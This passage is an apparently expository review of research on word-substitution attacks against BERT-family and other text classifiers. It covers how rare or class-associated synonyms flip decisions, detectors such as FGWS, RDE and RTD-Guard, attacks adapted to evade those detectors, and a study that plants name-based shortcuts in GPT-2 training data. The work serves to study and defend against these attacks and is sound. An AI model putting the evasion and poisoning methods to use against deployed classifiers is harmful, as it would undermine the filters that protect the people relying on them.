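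This may apply less to BERT and its relatives because they were first trained on general text. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) tested how well a simple classifier could identify a word from the vector BERT gives it. Accuracy fell as words became more common, possibly because common words have more senses and their vectors are more spread out. The test left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences in BERT's original training data, so it doesn't cover the rarest words. A word that is easy to identify may also lack a reliable link to positive or negative sentiment. Still, the result fits the difference between RoBERTa and the LSTM in the tests above.

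### A detector based on word frequency

Mozes and colleagues used the frequency gap to build a detector called frequency-guided word substitutions, or FGWS. It replaces the rare words in a text with common ones and checks whether the classifier becomes less sure of its decision. For a text X, the steps are:

1. Find every word whose log frequency is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these words, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a set of general-purpose word vectors (six neighbours on IMDb, eight on SST-2).
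3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that it is more frequent than the word itself. Call the resulting text X*.
4. Give both texts to the classifier. If y is the class it chose for X, flag X as adversarial when F_y(X) − F_y(X*) > γ.

The threshold δ determines which words count as rare. Mozes and colleagues tried 11 values for each classifier and dataset and kept the one that worked best for detecting examples made with PRIORITIZED. The second threshold, γ, is the fall in confidence at which the detector flags a text. They set it so that the detector flagged at most 10% of ordinary texts in a validation set.

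In the film review that PWWS had altered, FGWS changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet". RoBERTa then classified the review as positive with 99.9% confidence, so its confidence in the negative class fell from 0.563 to about 0.001. FGWS flags the review at any threshold γ below this drop of 0.562.

FGWS can also cause an error on an ordinary text. One SST-2 sentence mentioned "a tony hawk skating video" and "jersey shore techno". The detector changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and "techno" to "music", among other words, and RoBERTa's decision flipped from negative to positive. FGWS can also miss an attack that uses a fairly common word. The genetic attack flipped the decision on one IMDb review by replacing "old" with "ancient", which had a log frequency of 5.06, or about 160 occurrences. That frequency was not below δ, so the detector did not replace the word.

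Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with DISP, an earlier detector that uses two BERT-based models to find altered words and predict the originals. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful adversarial texts that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaltered texts it flags. The F1 score combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged texts that are adversarial. The results are for RoBERTa, with equal numbers of adversarial and unaltered texts.

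| Dataset | Attack | FGWS: TPR | DISP: TPR | FGWS: F1 | DISP: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | RANDOM | 83.5% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 73.6% |
| IMDb | PRIORITIZED | 92.0% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| IMDb | Genetic | 81.5% | 70.4% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 76.4% | 66.2% | 82.3% | 75.4% |
| SST-2 | RANDOM | 61.3% | 66.2% | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| SST-2 | PRIORITIZED | 74.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% | 76.3% |
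| SST-2 | Genetic | 57.0% | 57.2% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 65.6% | 59.6% | 74.2% | 69.6% |

The two detectors had almost the same false-positive rates, at 9.3% for FGWS and 9.4% for DISP on IMDb, and 11.4% and 11.9% on SST-2. FGWS was clearly better on IMDb, but the results on SST-2 were mixed. DISP can also catch attacks that misspell words, which FGWS was not designed to do.

The F1 scores would be much lower for a filter that receives few attacks. If one review in 100 had been attacked with PWWS, a detector with FGWS's rates on IMDb would flag about 12 unaltered reviews for every attacked one. The operator could reduce false alarms by raising γ. At false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS still caught 34% to 90% of adversarial reviews on IMDb, depending on the attack and the rate.

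A simpler method replaces only out-of-vocabulary words, each with a random similar word from the training vocabulary. After PWWS had cut the LSTM's accuracy on IMDb to 1.6%, this method raised it to 17.3% and FGWS raised it to 57.1%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from words that occurred in the training texts, although FGWS also chose its substitutes more carefully.

### Does the detector work because the words are rare?

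Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, found that successful attacks can often be undone without considering word frequency. They attacked a convolutional network for AG News with TextFooler and then masked words at random. With 40% of the words masked, the network correctly classified over 90% of the ordinary texts and about half of the adversarial ones. Attacks stop as soon as the classifier's decision changes, often when the text is only just misclassified, so many kinds of change can reverse the decision. The success of FGWS is therefore weaker evidence for the role of rare words than it first appears.

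Wang and colleagues built a detector that uses this fragility. It makes 25 copies of a text, replaces many words in each with random synonyms, and flags the text if the copies' combined vote differs from the classifier's original decision. They compared it with FGWS on three datasets, three classifiers and five attacks, including PWWS, TextFooler and SememePSO. On attacked IMDb reviews, FGWS raised BERT's average accuracy from 14.6% to 82.0%, while their detector raised it to 88.7%. Their detector had the higher average for every classifier and dataset.

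### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacker in those tests did not know about the detector. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that could query the classifier and the detector together, using the convolutional network on AG News. Without a detector, PWWS reduced the network's accuracy to 37.1%. FGWS restored this to 75.8% when the attacker was unaware of it, but only to 45.4% when the attack could query it, whereas the random method still reached 81.4%.

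Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks got past FGWS by using only common words, but they did not report the frequencies of the words chosen. An attack could also evade FGWS with a rare word for which the detector finds no useful substitute. If Wang and colleagues are right, attacks on this network can succeed without rare words, and the weak results in Mozes and colleagues' equal-frequency trial came at least partly from the shortage of candidates.

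*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) tested a different kind of informed attacker. Its own detector, RDE, flags texts whose internal representation in the classifier is unlike those of the training texts. To evade RDE, the attacks kept changing words after the classifier's decision had flipped, until the text looked more like a typical member of the wrong class. RDE became worse at catching these attacks and FGWS became slightly better, probably because there were more altered words to detect. But the attacks were designed to evade RDE, and nothing in that design discouraged rare words.

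### Later tests on BAE and tighter attacks

Yoo and colleagues also compared the detectors on BAE and TF-adj, two attacks that rely less on rare words. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on similarity and grammar. The researchers scored each detector by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen adversarial text a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%.

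FGWS scored 90.8% on PWWS against BERT on IMDb, 78.4% on TF-adj and 70.9% on BAE. On SST-2, its score for BAE was only 60.3%. Yoo and colleagues attribute the drop to FGWS's reliance on rare words, even though they had tuned its frequency threshold separately for each attack. All the adversarial texts in this comparison had fooled the classifier, so many successful attacks have no clear effect on word frequency, or at least none that FGWS can detect. Hauser and colleagues also found that BERT-Attack differed from TextFooler and PWWS in the frequency of its replacement words. They suggest that attacks limited to close synonyms end up using words unknown to the model, while BERT-Attack's looser rules allow more effective replacements.

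A count of single words also misses unusual combinations of common words, which *Less is More* (2023) studies through the frequency of word sequences.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors rely more on context than on word frequency. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise words that another model has put into a text. It masks the five words that ELECTRA rates most likely to be substitutes and flags the text if the classifier's confidence then changes by more than about 0.3. It needs no adversarial examples for training and runs the classifier only twice per text. The table gives AUC scores for BERT on IMDb.

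| Attack | FGWS | RDE | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 90.8% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| TextFooler | 87.3% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| TF-adj | 78.4% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| BAE | 70.9% | 95.6% | 98.1% |

RTD-Guard had the highest AUC of seven detectors in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. It did as well on BAE as on PWWS, probably because ELECTRA was trained on words proposed by a masked language model, and BAE also gets its words from one. Words that look out of place in their sentence therefore seem to be a more reliable sign of these attacks than rare words.

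The adversarial texts came from the collection that Yoo and colleagues published in 2022, so the attacks could not have been adapted to the new detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) presents a word-substitution attack aimed at detectors, but leaves those that rely on randomness, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, for future work.

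## Frequency of word sequences: six attacks compared

In *Less is More* (2023, revised 2024), Ning Lu and colleagues count short sequences of words as well as single words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. "Will be impressed" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams ("will be" and "be impressed") and one 3-gram.

### The average frequency of a text

Let φ(g) be the number of times the n-gram g occurs in the classifier's training texts. A text X of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams, and its n-gram frequency is their average count:

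Φₙ(X) = [φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_{L−n+1})] / (L − n + 1).

If a substitution turns X into X′, the change in frequency is

ΔΦₙ = Φₙ(X′) − Φₙ(X),

and the substitution is frequency-decreasing when ΔΦₙ is below zero. The same substitution can raise the frequency for one value of n and lower it for another. Lu and colleagues give an example from a 16-word film review, which doubts that "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread". The genetic attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning".

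| Before | Count | After | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| impressed | 6 | stunning | 22 |
| be impressed | 1 | be stunning | 0 |
| impressed by | 4 | stunning by | 0 |

The average word count rises by (22 − 6)/16 = 1, while the average count of the 15 word pairs falls by (1 + 4)/15, or about 0.33. "Be stunning by" is ungrammatical, which is probably why it never occurs in the training texts. A pair count therefore partly measures how well a word fits its context.

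These averages use raw counts, whereas Mozes and colleagues used logarithms, so common words affect the averages far more. Suppose an attack replaces one word that occurs 5,000 times with one that occurs 500 times, and ten other words with words whose counts are each 100 higher. The total count falls by 3,500, so the text is classed as frequency-decreasing although ten of its eleven substitutions raised the frequency.

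### How often successful attacks lower the frequency

Lu and colleagues tested the genetic attack, PWWS, TextFooler, SememePSO, LocalSearch and HotFlip. LocalSearch, from 2022, takes its candidate words from HowNet and makes the most damaging substitution at each step. HotFlip, from 2018, takes its candidate words from counter-fitted embeddings. It needs access to the classifier's internals because it uses gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the classifier's error.

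The attacks targeted a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The models were trained on either 20,000 IMDb reviews averaging 255 words or 10,000 AG News items averaging 43 words. The attacks ran on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. The table covers only the successful adversarial texts.

| Length of sequence | Frequency lower | Unchanged | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
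| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Each figure is a plain average over 36 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. Most combinations are close to the average for single words, but when HotFlip attacked the LSTM on IMDb, only 63.3% of the successful texts had a lower word frequency, and 29.8% had a higher one. HotFlip also accounts for part of the advantage of word pairs. Without HotFlip, the shares are 92.8% for single words and 94.3% for pairs, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points.

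The measure works less well for longer sequences because most of them never occur in the training texts. If a four-word sequence has a count of 0 before the substitution, its frequency cannot fall. Lu and colleagues found that, on average, in 97% of the cases where the frequency did not change, neither the old sequence nor the new one had occurred in training.

They conclude that word pairs best account for the attacks, though they cannot explain why. That ranking depends on how one treats texts whose frequency did not change. Among the other texts, the share with a lower frequency rises with sequence length, from 92% for single words to 96% for pairs and 98% for three- and four-word sequences. A sequence that occurs in the training texts is usually a familiar phrase, and replacing one of its words with almost any synonym will produce a rarer sequence. High percentages for longer sequences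 are therefore weak evidence about what fools a classifier.

The figure for single words has a similar problem, because Mozes and colleagues' RANDOM baseline also produced much rarer words but rarely fooled RoBERTa. To interpret the 93.5% for pairs, we would need to know how often replacing words with random synonyms lowers a text's pair frequency.

### Substitutions that raise or lower frequency

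A more direct test is to change the frequency deliberately and measure the effect on the classifier. In the revised version of *Less is More*, random substitutions reduce accuracy more when they lower frequency than when they raise it. The 2023 version tested a convolutional network on two altered copies of every IMDb test review, one with lower frequency and one with higher. The network was about as confident in the true class for the higher-frequency copies as for the originals, but less confident for the lower-frequency copies.

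No attack chose these substitutions for their effect on the classifier, so the damage is not a by-product of an attack's search. But the words replaced to lower the frequency probably differ from those replaced to raise it. Lowering the frequency is easiest with common words, which tend to be more salient, while raising it requires a word that has a more common synonym.

Lu and colleagues also ran two versions of TextFooler and SememePSO on 1,000 IMDb reviews. One version could use only candidates rarer than the replaced word, and the other only more common ones. The researchers dropped words from the larger candidate set to make the two sets the same size. The table gives attack success rates.

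| Attack and victim | More common candidates | Rarer candidates |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 12.0% | 37.6% |
| TextFooler, LSTM | 13.5% | 39.9% |
| TextFooler, convolutional network | 16.6% | 44.2% |
| SememePSO, BERT | 46.9% | 64.2% |
| SememePSO, LSTM | 43.5% | 60.1% |
| SememePSO, convolutional network | 42.5% | 69.3% |

This is stronger evidence for an effect of rarity than the shares of adversarial texts. It is also stronger than the trial by Mozes and colleagues that allowed only equally frequent replacements, because the number of candidates cannot explain the difference here. However, both attacks had fewer candidates than usual. In the original tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded on about 85% of IMDb reviews against BERT, more than twice its rate with the rarer candidates here.

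The result for BERT may be compatible with the earlier finding that the most damaging synonyms against RoBERTa were no rarer than random ones. Nearly all the synonyms in that comparison were probably rarer than the original word. It may matter that a replacement is rarer than the word it replaces, but not much how far it is rarer. The two studies also used different models and candidate sources, which could also explain the difference.

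Lu and colleagues matched the two sets only in size, so the rarer candidates may also be further in meaning from the original word, fit the sentence less well or differ in how strongly they are associated with each class. For example, a common synonym of "great" has probably appeared in many positive reviews, whereas a rare one may not have.

### Training guided by frequency

If classifiers fail because they have seen too little of certain words, training them on those words should help. Adversarial training does this by altering the training texts in ways that make them harder to classify while keeping their true class. Lu and colleagues adapted a method from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, in which Zhou and colleagues replaced each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the word and its synonyms:

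v = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s₁ to s_K are the vectors and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The network never receives a single synonym in place of the word, only a blend of several.

The usual version adjusts the weights with gradients, moving the blend towards whatever increases the classifier's error. The frequency-guided version ignores the classifier's error when it adjusts the weights. It increases the weight of candidates that lower the n-gram frequency:

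w_j ← w_j − α ΔΦₙ(s_j),

where α sets the size of the step. The method scales the changes in frequency before applying them and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

For single words, ΔΦ is the candidate's count minus the weighted average count of all the candidates. With three equally weighted candidates and invented counts of 1,000, 200 and 20, the average is 407, so the differences are +593, −207 and −387. The most common word loses weight and the rarest gains the most. For pairs, the method uses the counts of the pairs each candidate forms with the words on either side. It also updates all the counts during training, so a rare word becomes less rare as the blends use it.

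In the revised version of *Less is More*, after-attack accuracy on IMDb averaged 69.3% with frequency-guided training and 68.2% with gradient-guided training. On AG News, the averages were 85.5% and 86.1%. The 2023 version gives slightly different results. The next table shows its after-attack accuracy under LocalSearch for each classifier.

| Victim and dataset | Ordinary training | Gradients | Word frequency | Pair frequency |
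|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDb | 2.0% | 69.6% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.9% | 70.1% | 66.4% | 68.7% |
| BERT, IMDb | 3.5% | 58.5% | 63.3% | 64.4% |
| Convolutional network, AG News | 52.1% | 83.1% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| LSTM, AG News | 55.3% | 87.3% | 84.9% | 85.6% |
| BERT, AG News | 50.2% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

The advantage of frequency guidance on IMDb comes mainly from the results for BERT. Pair frequency protected better than word frequency in all 12 comparisons, including those with the PWWS and LocalSearch attacks, though sometimes by only half a percentage point. It also reduced accuracy less on unaltered IMDb reviews, where the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.6% with pair frequency and to 83.8% with gradients.

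### Does similar robustness make frequency the cause?

Both methods train the classifier on blends of synonyms, which may explain why they give similar protection. Zhou and colleagues tested blending without guidance by removing the gradient step from their method. On IMDb, this lowered accuracy under PWWS from 81.4% to 73.6%, but under a version of the genetic attack with no language-model filter, it cut accuracy from 75.4% to 40.8%. Blending may therefore explain most of the protection against PWWS, while stronger attacks require some guidance as well. The closest control for frequency guidance would be the same training with randomly adjusted weights.

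Replacing words with random synonyms can also help without blending. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) presents a defence that replaces words in the training texts with new random synonyms in each round. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar baseline, which used random synonyms both in training and when classifying. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 35.0% to 78.2% on AG News, but only from 18.1% to 27.2% on IMDb. The two guided methods' similar results on AG News are therefore less informative than their results on IMDb, where random synonyms helped much less.

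Lu and colleagues found that both their own method and gradient-guided training made rare sequences more frequent in the training data and common ones less frequent. They take this as a sign that the two methods work similarly. But any method that replaces some occurrences of a common word with its various synonyms will tend to have the same effect, even if it chooses the synonyms at random.

Their better evidence comes from a simpler experiment on AG News that did include a random control. For each training text, they added a copy with half of its words replaced to make the n-gram frequency as low as possible, and then attacked the three classifiers with PWWS. Copies based on two-word or three-word sequences gave the best protection, while those based on four-word sequences did little better than random replacement. Choosing synonyms by frequency therefore seems to protect better than choosing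 them at random, at least on news items and against this attack.

However, the added copies keep the true class of the original text. If copies of positive reviews use a rare synonym of "great", that synonym becomes both more common in the training data and more strongly associated with the positive class. Either change could make the classifier harder to fool, and frequency-guided training always makes both changes at once.

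## Association with the wrong class: attacks on news and Yelp classifiers

Even a common synonym may flip a classifier's decision if people use it mostly in texts of another class.

### A bag-of-words example

A bag-of-words classifier treats a text as a collection of separate words and ignores their order. Naive Bayes, a classic example, compares how often each word occurs in the training texts of each class. Suppose it is trained on a million words each of positive and negative restaurant reviews and then receives the review "friendly staff, quick lunch". The counts in this example are made up.

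| Word | Count in positive reviews | Count in negative reviews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 600 | 300 | 2.00 |
| staff | 400 | 500 | 0.80 |
| quick | 300 | 200 | 1.50 |
| lunch | 450 | 500 | 0.90 |
| speedy | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |

If the two classes are equally common, the odds that the review is positive are the product of its words' ratios:

2.00 × 0.80 × 1.50 × 0.90 = 2.16,

or a probability of 2.16/3.16 = 68%. Replacing "quick" with "speedy" changes the product to 0.48 and the probability to 32%, so the classifier now rates the review negative. A speedy lunch is the same thing as a quick one. But in these training texts unhappy customers used "speedy" more often, perhaps when they demanded a speedy refund, and the classifier has no other information about the word.

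A rare word can have such a ratio by chance. If customers use a word equally often in positive and negative reviews, there is a 31% chance that at least three of four occurrences fall in negative reviews, but only about a 0.1% chance that at least 30 of 40 do. A long list of rare synonyms will therefore usually include some that occur more often in the wrong class by chance.

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, explain that attacks succeed because a language has so many words compared with the size of a training set that many of them correlate with a class by accident. Their attack, which changed about 10% of the words in a text, lowered the accuracy of Naive Bayes on Yelp reviews from 88.0% to 44.5%, while random changes lowered it only to 86.8%. Because Naive Bayes is a bag-of-words model here, only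 the words' association with classes can produce that difference.

Neural networks also use word order and context, so the explanation may cover them less fully. The attack cut an LSTM's accuracy on the same reviews from 94.7% to 33.2%. But the LSTM was still 80.8% accurate on the texts that Kuleshov and colleagues had altered to fool Naive Bayes. If it had relied on the same word counts, those texts should have lowered its accuracy more. The comparison is only a rough guide, since a text that barely fools one classifier often doesn't fool another.

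### Class frequencies in four attacks on BERT

Hauser and colleagues measured class association in attacks on BERT. They trained one model on 120,000 AG News items in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology) and another on 199,237 positive and negative Yelp reviews of at most 80 words. They then ran four attacks from the TextAttack toolkit on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. In the table, "true class" is the share of words whose relative frequency is highest in the text's true class.

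| Dataset | Attack | Replaced words: median count | Replacement words: median count | Replaced words: true class | Replacement words: true class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 67.3% | 24.6% | 85.0% |
| AG News | PWWS | 889 | 24 | 60.0% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 65.9% | 22.9% | 79.4% |
| AG News | BAE | 617 | 4 | 52.7% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
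| Yelp | TextFooler | 4,240 | 19 | 72.8% | 44.6% | 90.5% |
| Yelp | PWWS | 5,715 | 13 | 74.6% | 33.8% | 92.2% |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 4,521 | 3,398 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 93.5% |
| Yelp | BAE | 4,601 | 44 | 76.0% | 41.9% | 31.5% |

Hauser and colleagues conclude that attacks often introduce words that are relatively more frequent in another class. They add that nobody would be surprised if such words fooled a bag-of-words model.

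They do not compare the shares with chance, but the number of classes gives a rough baseline. A word with no link to any class would be most frequent in the true class about 25% of the time on AG News and 50% on Yelp. TextFooler's 24.6% on AG News is almost exactly chance. Its replacements removed evidence for the true class, but the figure does not show that they added evidence for a particular wrong one. On Yelp, all four attacks are below 50%, with the share of replacement words that are more frequent in the wrong class ranging from 55% for TextFooler to 66% for PWWS.

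The measure is noisy for rare words. TextFooler's replacements on Yelp have a median of 19 occurrences. Even if reviewers use a word equally in both classes, 19 occurrences have a 36% chance of splitting at least as unevenly as 12 to 7.

BAE's 9.3% on AG News is even harder to interpret. Half of its replacement words occurred four times or fewer, so many probably never occurred in the training texts. Hauser and colleagues do not explain how they classed such words. If they counted unseen words as not belonging to the true class, those words alone could lower the share far below 25%.

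BERT-Attack is the most informative case because its replacement words are common. By median frequency, its replacements on Yelp are only slightly rarer than the words they replace, while TextFooler's are over 200 times rarer. BERT-Attack still succeeded on 93% of the reviews, so an attack on BERT does not need rare words. About 64% of its replacements on Yelp lean towards the wrong class. If a word occurs thousands of times, chance would rarely move its split between the classes by more than a percentage point or two, so most of these leans probably reflect how people write reviews. The evidence is weaker on AG News, where BERT-Attack's 22.9% is barely below chance, although its replacements clearly lack the link to the true class that two-thirds of the replaced words had.

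On Yelp, the replacements' association with the wrong class probably comes partly from changes in meaning. BERT-Attack can replace praise with criticism, and human judges seldom agreed that its replacements kept the meaning. PWWS offers cleaner evidence because it uses WordNet synonyms. Its replacements are even more associated with the wrong class, but they are so rare that chance may account for much of the association.

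The table also lacks a comparison with random candidates. Attacks begin with salient words, which tend to be typical of the true class, so a randomly chosen synonym would usually be less typical of it. But synonyms of a sports word may also be sports words, in which case random replacements on AG News would score above 25%. Computing the same shares for the RANDOM attack of Mozes and colleagues would show how much of the lean comes from the candidate set.

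### Spurious correlations between words and classes

Research on training data offers a reason why classifiers learn such associations. A correlation between a word and a class is called spurious if it helps a classifier on its training data without reflecting the task. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a class's share of the texts containing a word with its share of all texts:

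PMI(w, y) = log [p(y | w) / p(y)].

In the restaurant example, three-quarters of the occurrences of "speedy" are in negative reviews, so its PMI with the negative class is log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41. A word that occurs only once, in a negative review, gets log(1/0.5) = 0.69, the highest possible value. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that a strict PMI ranking would therefore be topped by words that occur only once. They use a statistic that takes the number of occurrences n into account:

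z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share of the word's occurrences in the class and p₀ is the share expected without any correlation. For "speedy", with 40 occurrences, z is 3.2. With four occurrences and the same three-to-one split, it would be 1.0.

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold to avoid false positives, which works out to a z of about 5. In a balanced two-class dataset, a word with 19 occurrences can't reach that threshold, because z would be only 4.4 even if every occurrence fell in one class. A word with 3,398 occurrences would reach it with only 54.3% of them in one class. The test can therefore confirm a slight association with one class for words as common as BERT-Attack's typical replacements on Yelp, but it can't confirm even an extreme association for words as rare as TextFooler's.

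Slight leans do affect classifiers. Gardner and colleagues examined ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the model single words as input and compared words with high and low z. The average probability of the associated class was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". The high-z words included very common ones such as "for", "to" and "there". For RoBERTa on a similar task, the difference was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so a word's effect in a full sentence may be larger or smaller than these figures.

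A test on terms of service suggests that common words moderately associated with the wrong class are more useful to an attacker than rare words strongly associated with it. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) targets a classifier that looks for unfair contract clauses. Inserting eight words with high PMI for the "fair" class into unfair clauses lowered accuracy from 80% to about 76%. Inserting eight words chosen by local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by how often the word and the class occur together, lowered it to about 60%. Because the words were inserted rather than substituted, they did not have to be synonyms of anything.

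### Where the correlations come from

Accidental correlations fade as a dataset grows, because the split of each word's occurrences approaches its true value. Correlations that come from the way people write or collect texts do not. Gardner and colleagues model the second kind with a person who gathers reviews and discards a negative one containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the remaining reviews that contain the word, the positive share is

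p(positive | amazing) = 1/(2 − r),

which is 50% if r is 0 and 67% if r is 0.5, however many reviews the person collects. Luck can explain many of the leans in TextFooler's rare words, while those in BERT-Attack's common words need an explanation of this second kind.

Gardner and colleagues go further and call every correlation between a single word and a class spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word gives any information about the class, and argue that data for testing language understanding should have this property. They say even "amazing" should not count as evidence of a positive review, because it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, though they accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. The narrower definition seems more helpful for word-substitution attacks, because replacing "amazing" with a weaker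 word changes the review, but replacing "quick" with "speedy" doesn't.

Balancing the training data so that each word occurs equally often in every class would remove these single-word cues. However, *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that a model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of them. An attacker could then look for synonyms that form misleading combinations with the words around them.

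### Tests of classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, directly controlled which class a name was associated with. They trained the 2019 language model GPT-2 to classify excerpts from IMDb reviews, and edited 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. In test reviews that already mentioned an actor, they then replaced that actor's name with one of these, matched for gender, and left the rest of the review unchanged.

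With the original names, GPT-2 classified 84.1% of positive reviews and 69.9% of negative ones correctly. With the name linked to the opposite class, these figures fell to 54.3% and 33.4%, an average drop of 33 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence than the BERT table, because the experimenters created the association themselves and changed nothing else in the test texts.

A weaker association had a much smaller effect. When a name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews (about 25) and 80% of those were in one class, accuracy on reviews of the other class fell by 4 points. TextFooler's replacement words have similar counts, so a rare word that appears mostly in one class can influence a decision, though usually not by much. A name may also be easier for GPT-2 to learn as a cue than a synonym, since the name had no earlier association with either class in the model.

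Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads in the last layers responded to the name and pushed the output towards the class associated with that name. Copying the relevant internal signals into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews.

Most ordinary words carry far less information about the class than these planted names. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) calculated how uncertain the class of an IMDb review remains when it is known to contain a given word, and found high uncertainty for most words. They left out words that appear in fewer than 50 reviews, which would exclude many of the replacements that TextFooler and PWWS use. Their measure, entropy, also stays near its maximum for words that lean moderately toward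 one class. A word split 60 to 40 between two classes has 97% of the maximum entropy, but three such words favoring the same class would multiply the odds in Naive Bayes by 1.5³, or about 3.4.

A correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this by having a language model rewrite texts to remove a suspect feature while keeping the correct class the same. For BERT on SST-2 and IMDb, it found words that multiplied the odds of a class by about five on average. It could test five of these features on SST-2 and eight on IMDb, and removing them had no significant effect on BERT's decisions. On MNLI, which has sentence pairs like those in SNLI but from more genres, BERT relied on nine of ten features and RoBERTa on six. One feature that multiplied the odds by ten affected neither model.

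Ravuru and Srivastava expected the result for sentiment, since words such as "terrible" express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. The result also does not rule out a role for class association in attacks. Replacing "terrible" with "awful" swaps one negative cue for another, whereas an attacker searches for a synonym more associated with the positive class. The sentiment test used a single trained copy of BERT and did not include such a search.

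A word-substitution attack can exploit a strong association only if its candidate set includes a suitable word. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a BERT classifier for Amazon reviews that associated "back", "through" and "anything" with negative reviews. Inserting these three words into a positive review flipped the decision. But when Tung and colleagues replaced ten influential words in a negative review that contained them with WordNet synonyms, including "by" for "through" and "whatsoever" for "anything", the classifier still rated it negative.

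## Semantic similarity: what human judges found

Word-substitution attacks are supposed to preserve the meaning of a text. If a substitution changes the meaning, the classifier's new decision may be correct. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) gives an example from a positive film review. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT classified the result as negative, as many readers would.

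### Ratings of single replacements

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge word replacements from their four attacks on BERT. For each attack, they showed the workers 100 pairs of original and replacement words without context, and another 100 pairs inside 11-word fragments. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Ten workers rated each pair without context, and five rated each pair with context.

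In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same sentence and still mean different things. They also mixed in test pairs with obvious answers, such as "help" and "hindrance" or "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who got these wrong.

| Attack | Mean, without context | Above 5, without context | Mean, with context | Above 5, with context |
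|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 4 is neutral, so for all four attacks the workers disagreed, on average, that the replacements preserved the meaning. PWWS scored much lower when the workers could see the context. Hauser and colleagues explain that the synonyms it takes from WordNet are often related to the replaced word in a sense that doesn't fit the sentence. BAE scored lowest, although it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold.

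Papers introducing attacks had usually reported better ratings. Hauser and colleagues suspect this is because judges were asked whether two long documents were similar, and people tend to say yes if only a few words differ.

BAE changed the meaning most but fooled BERT on only 14% of AG News items and 32% of Yelp reviews, while TextFooler had the best ratings and succeeded on 85% and 90%. A change of meaning is therefore not enough to flip BERT's decision. The study can't show whether changing the meaning helps, because the workers rated only the words the attacks used, not the other candidates.

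### From single words to whole texts

Most attacks change several words in a text. Hauser and colleagues call a substitution valid if its average rating reaches a threshold, such as 5, and an attack valid only if all its substitutions are valid. Let q be the share of valid substitutions and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. Their estimate is then

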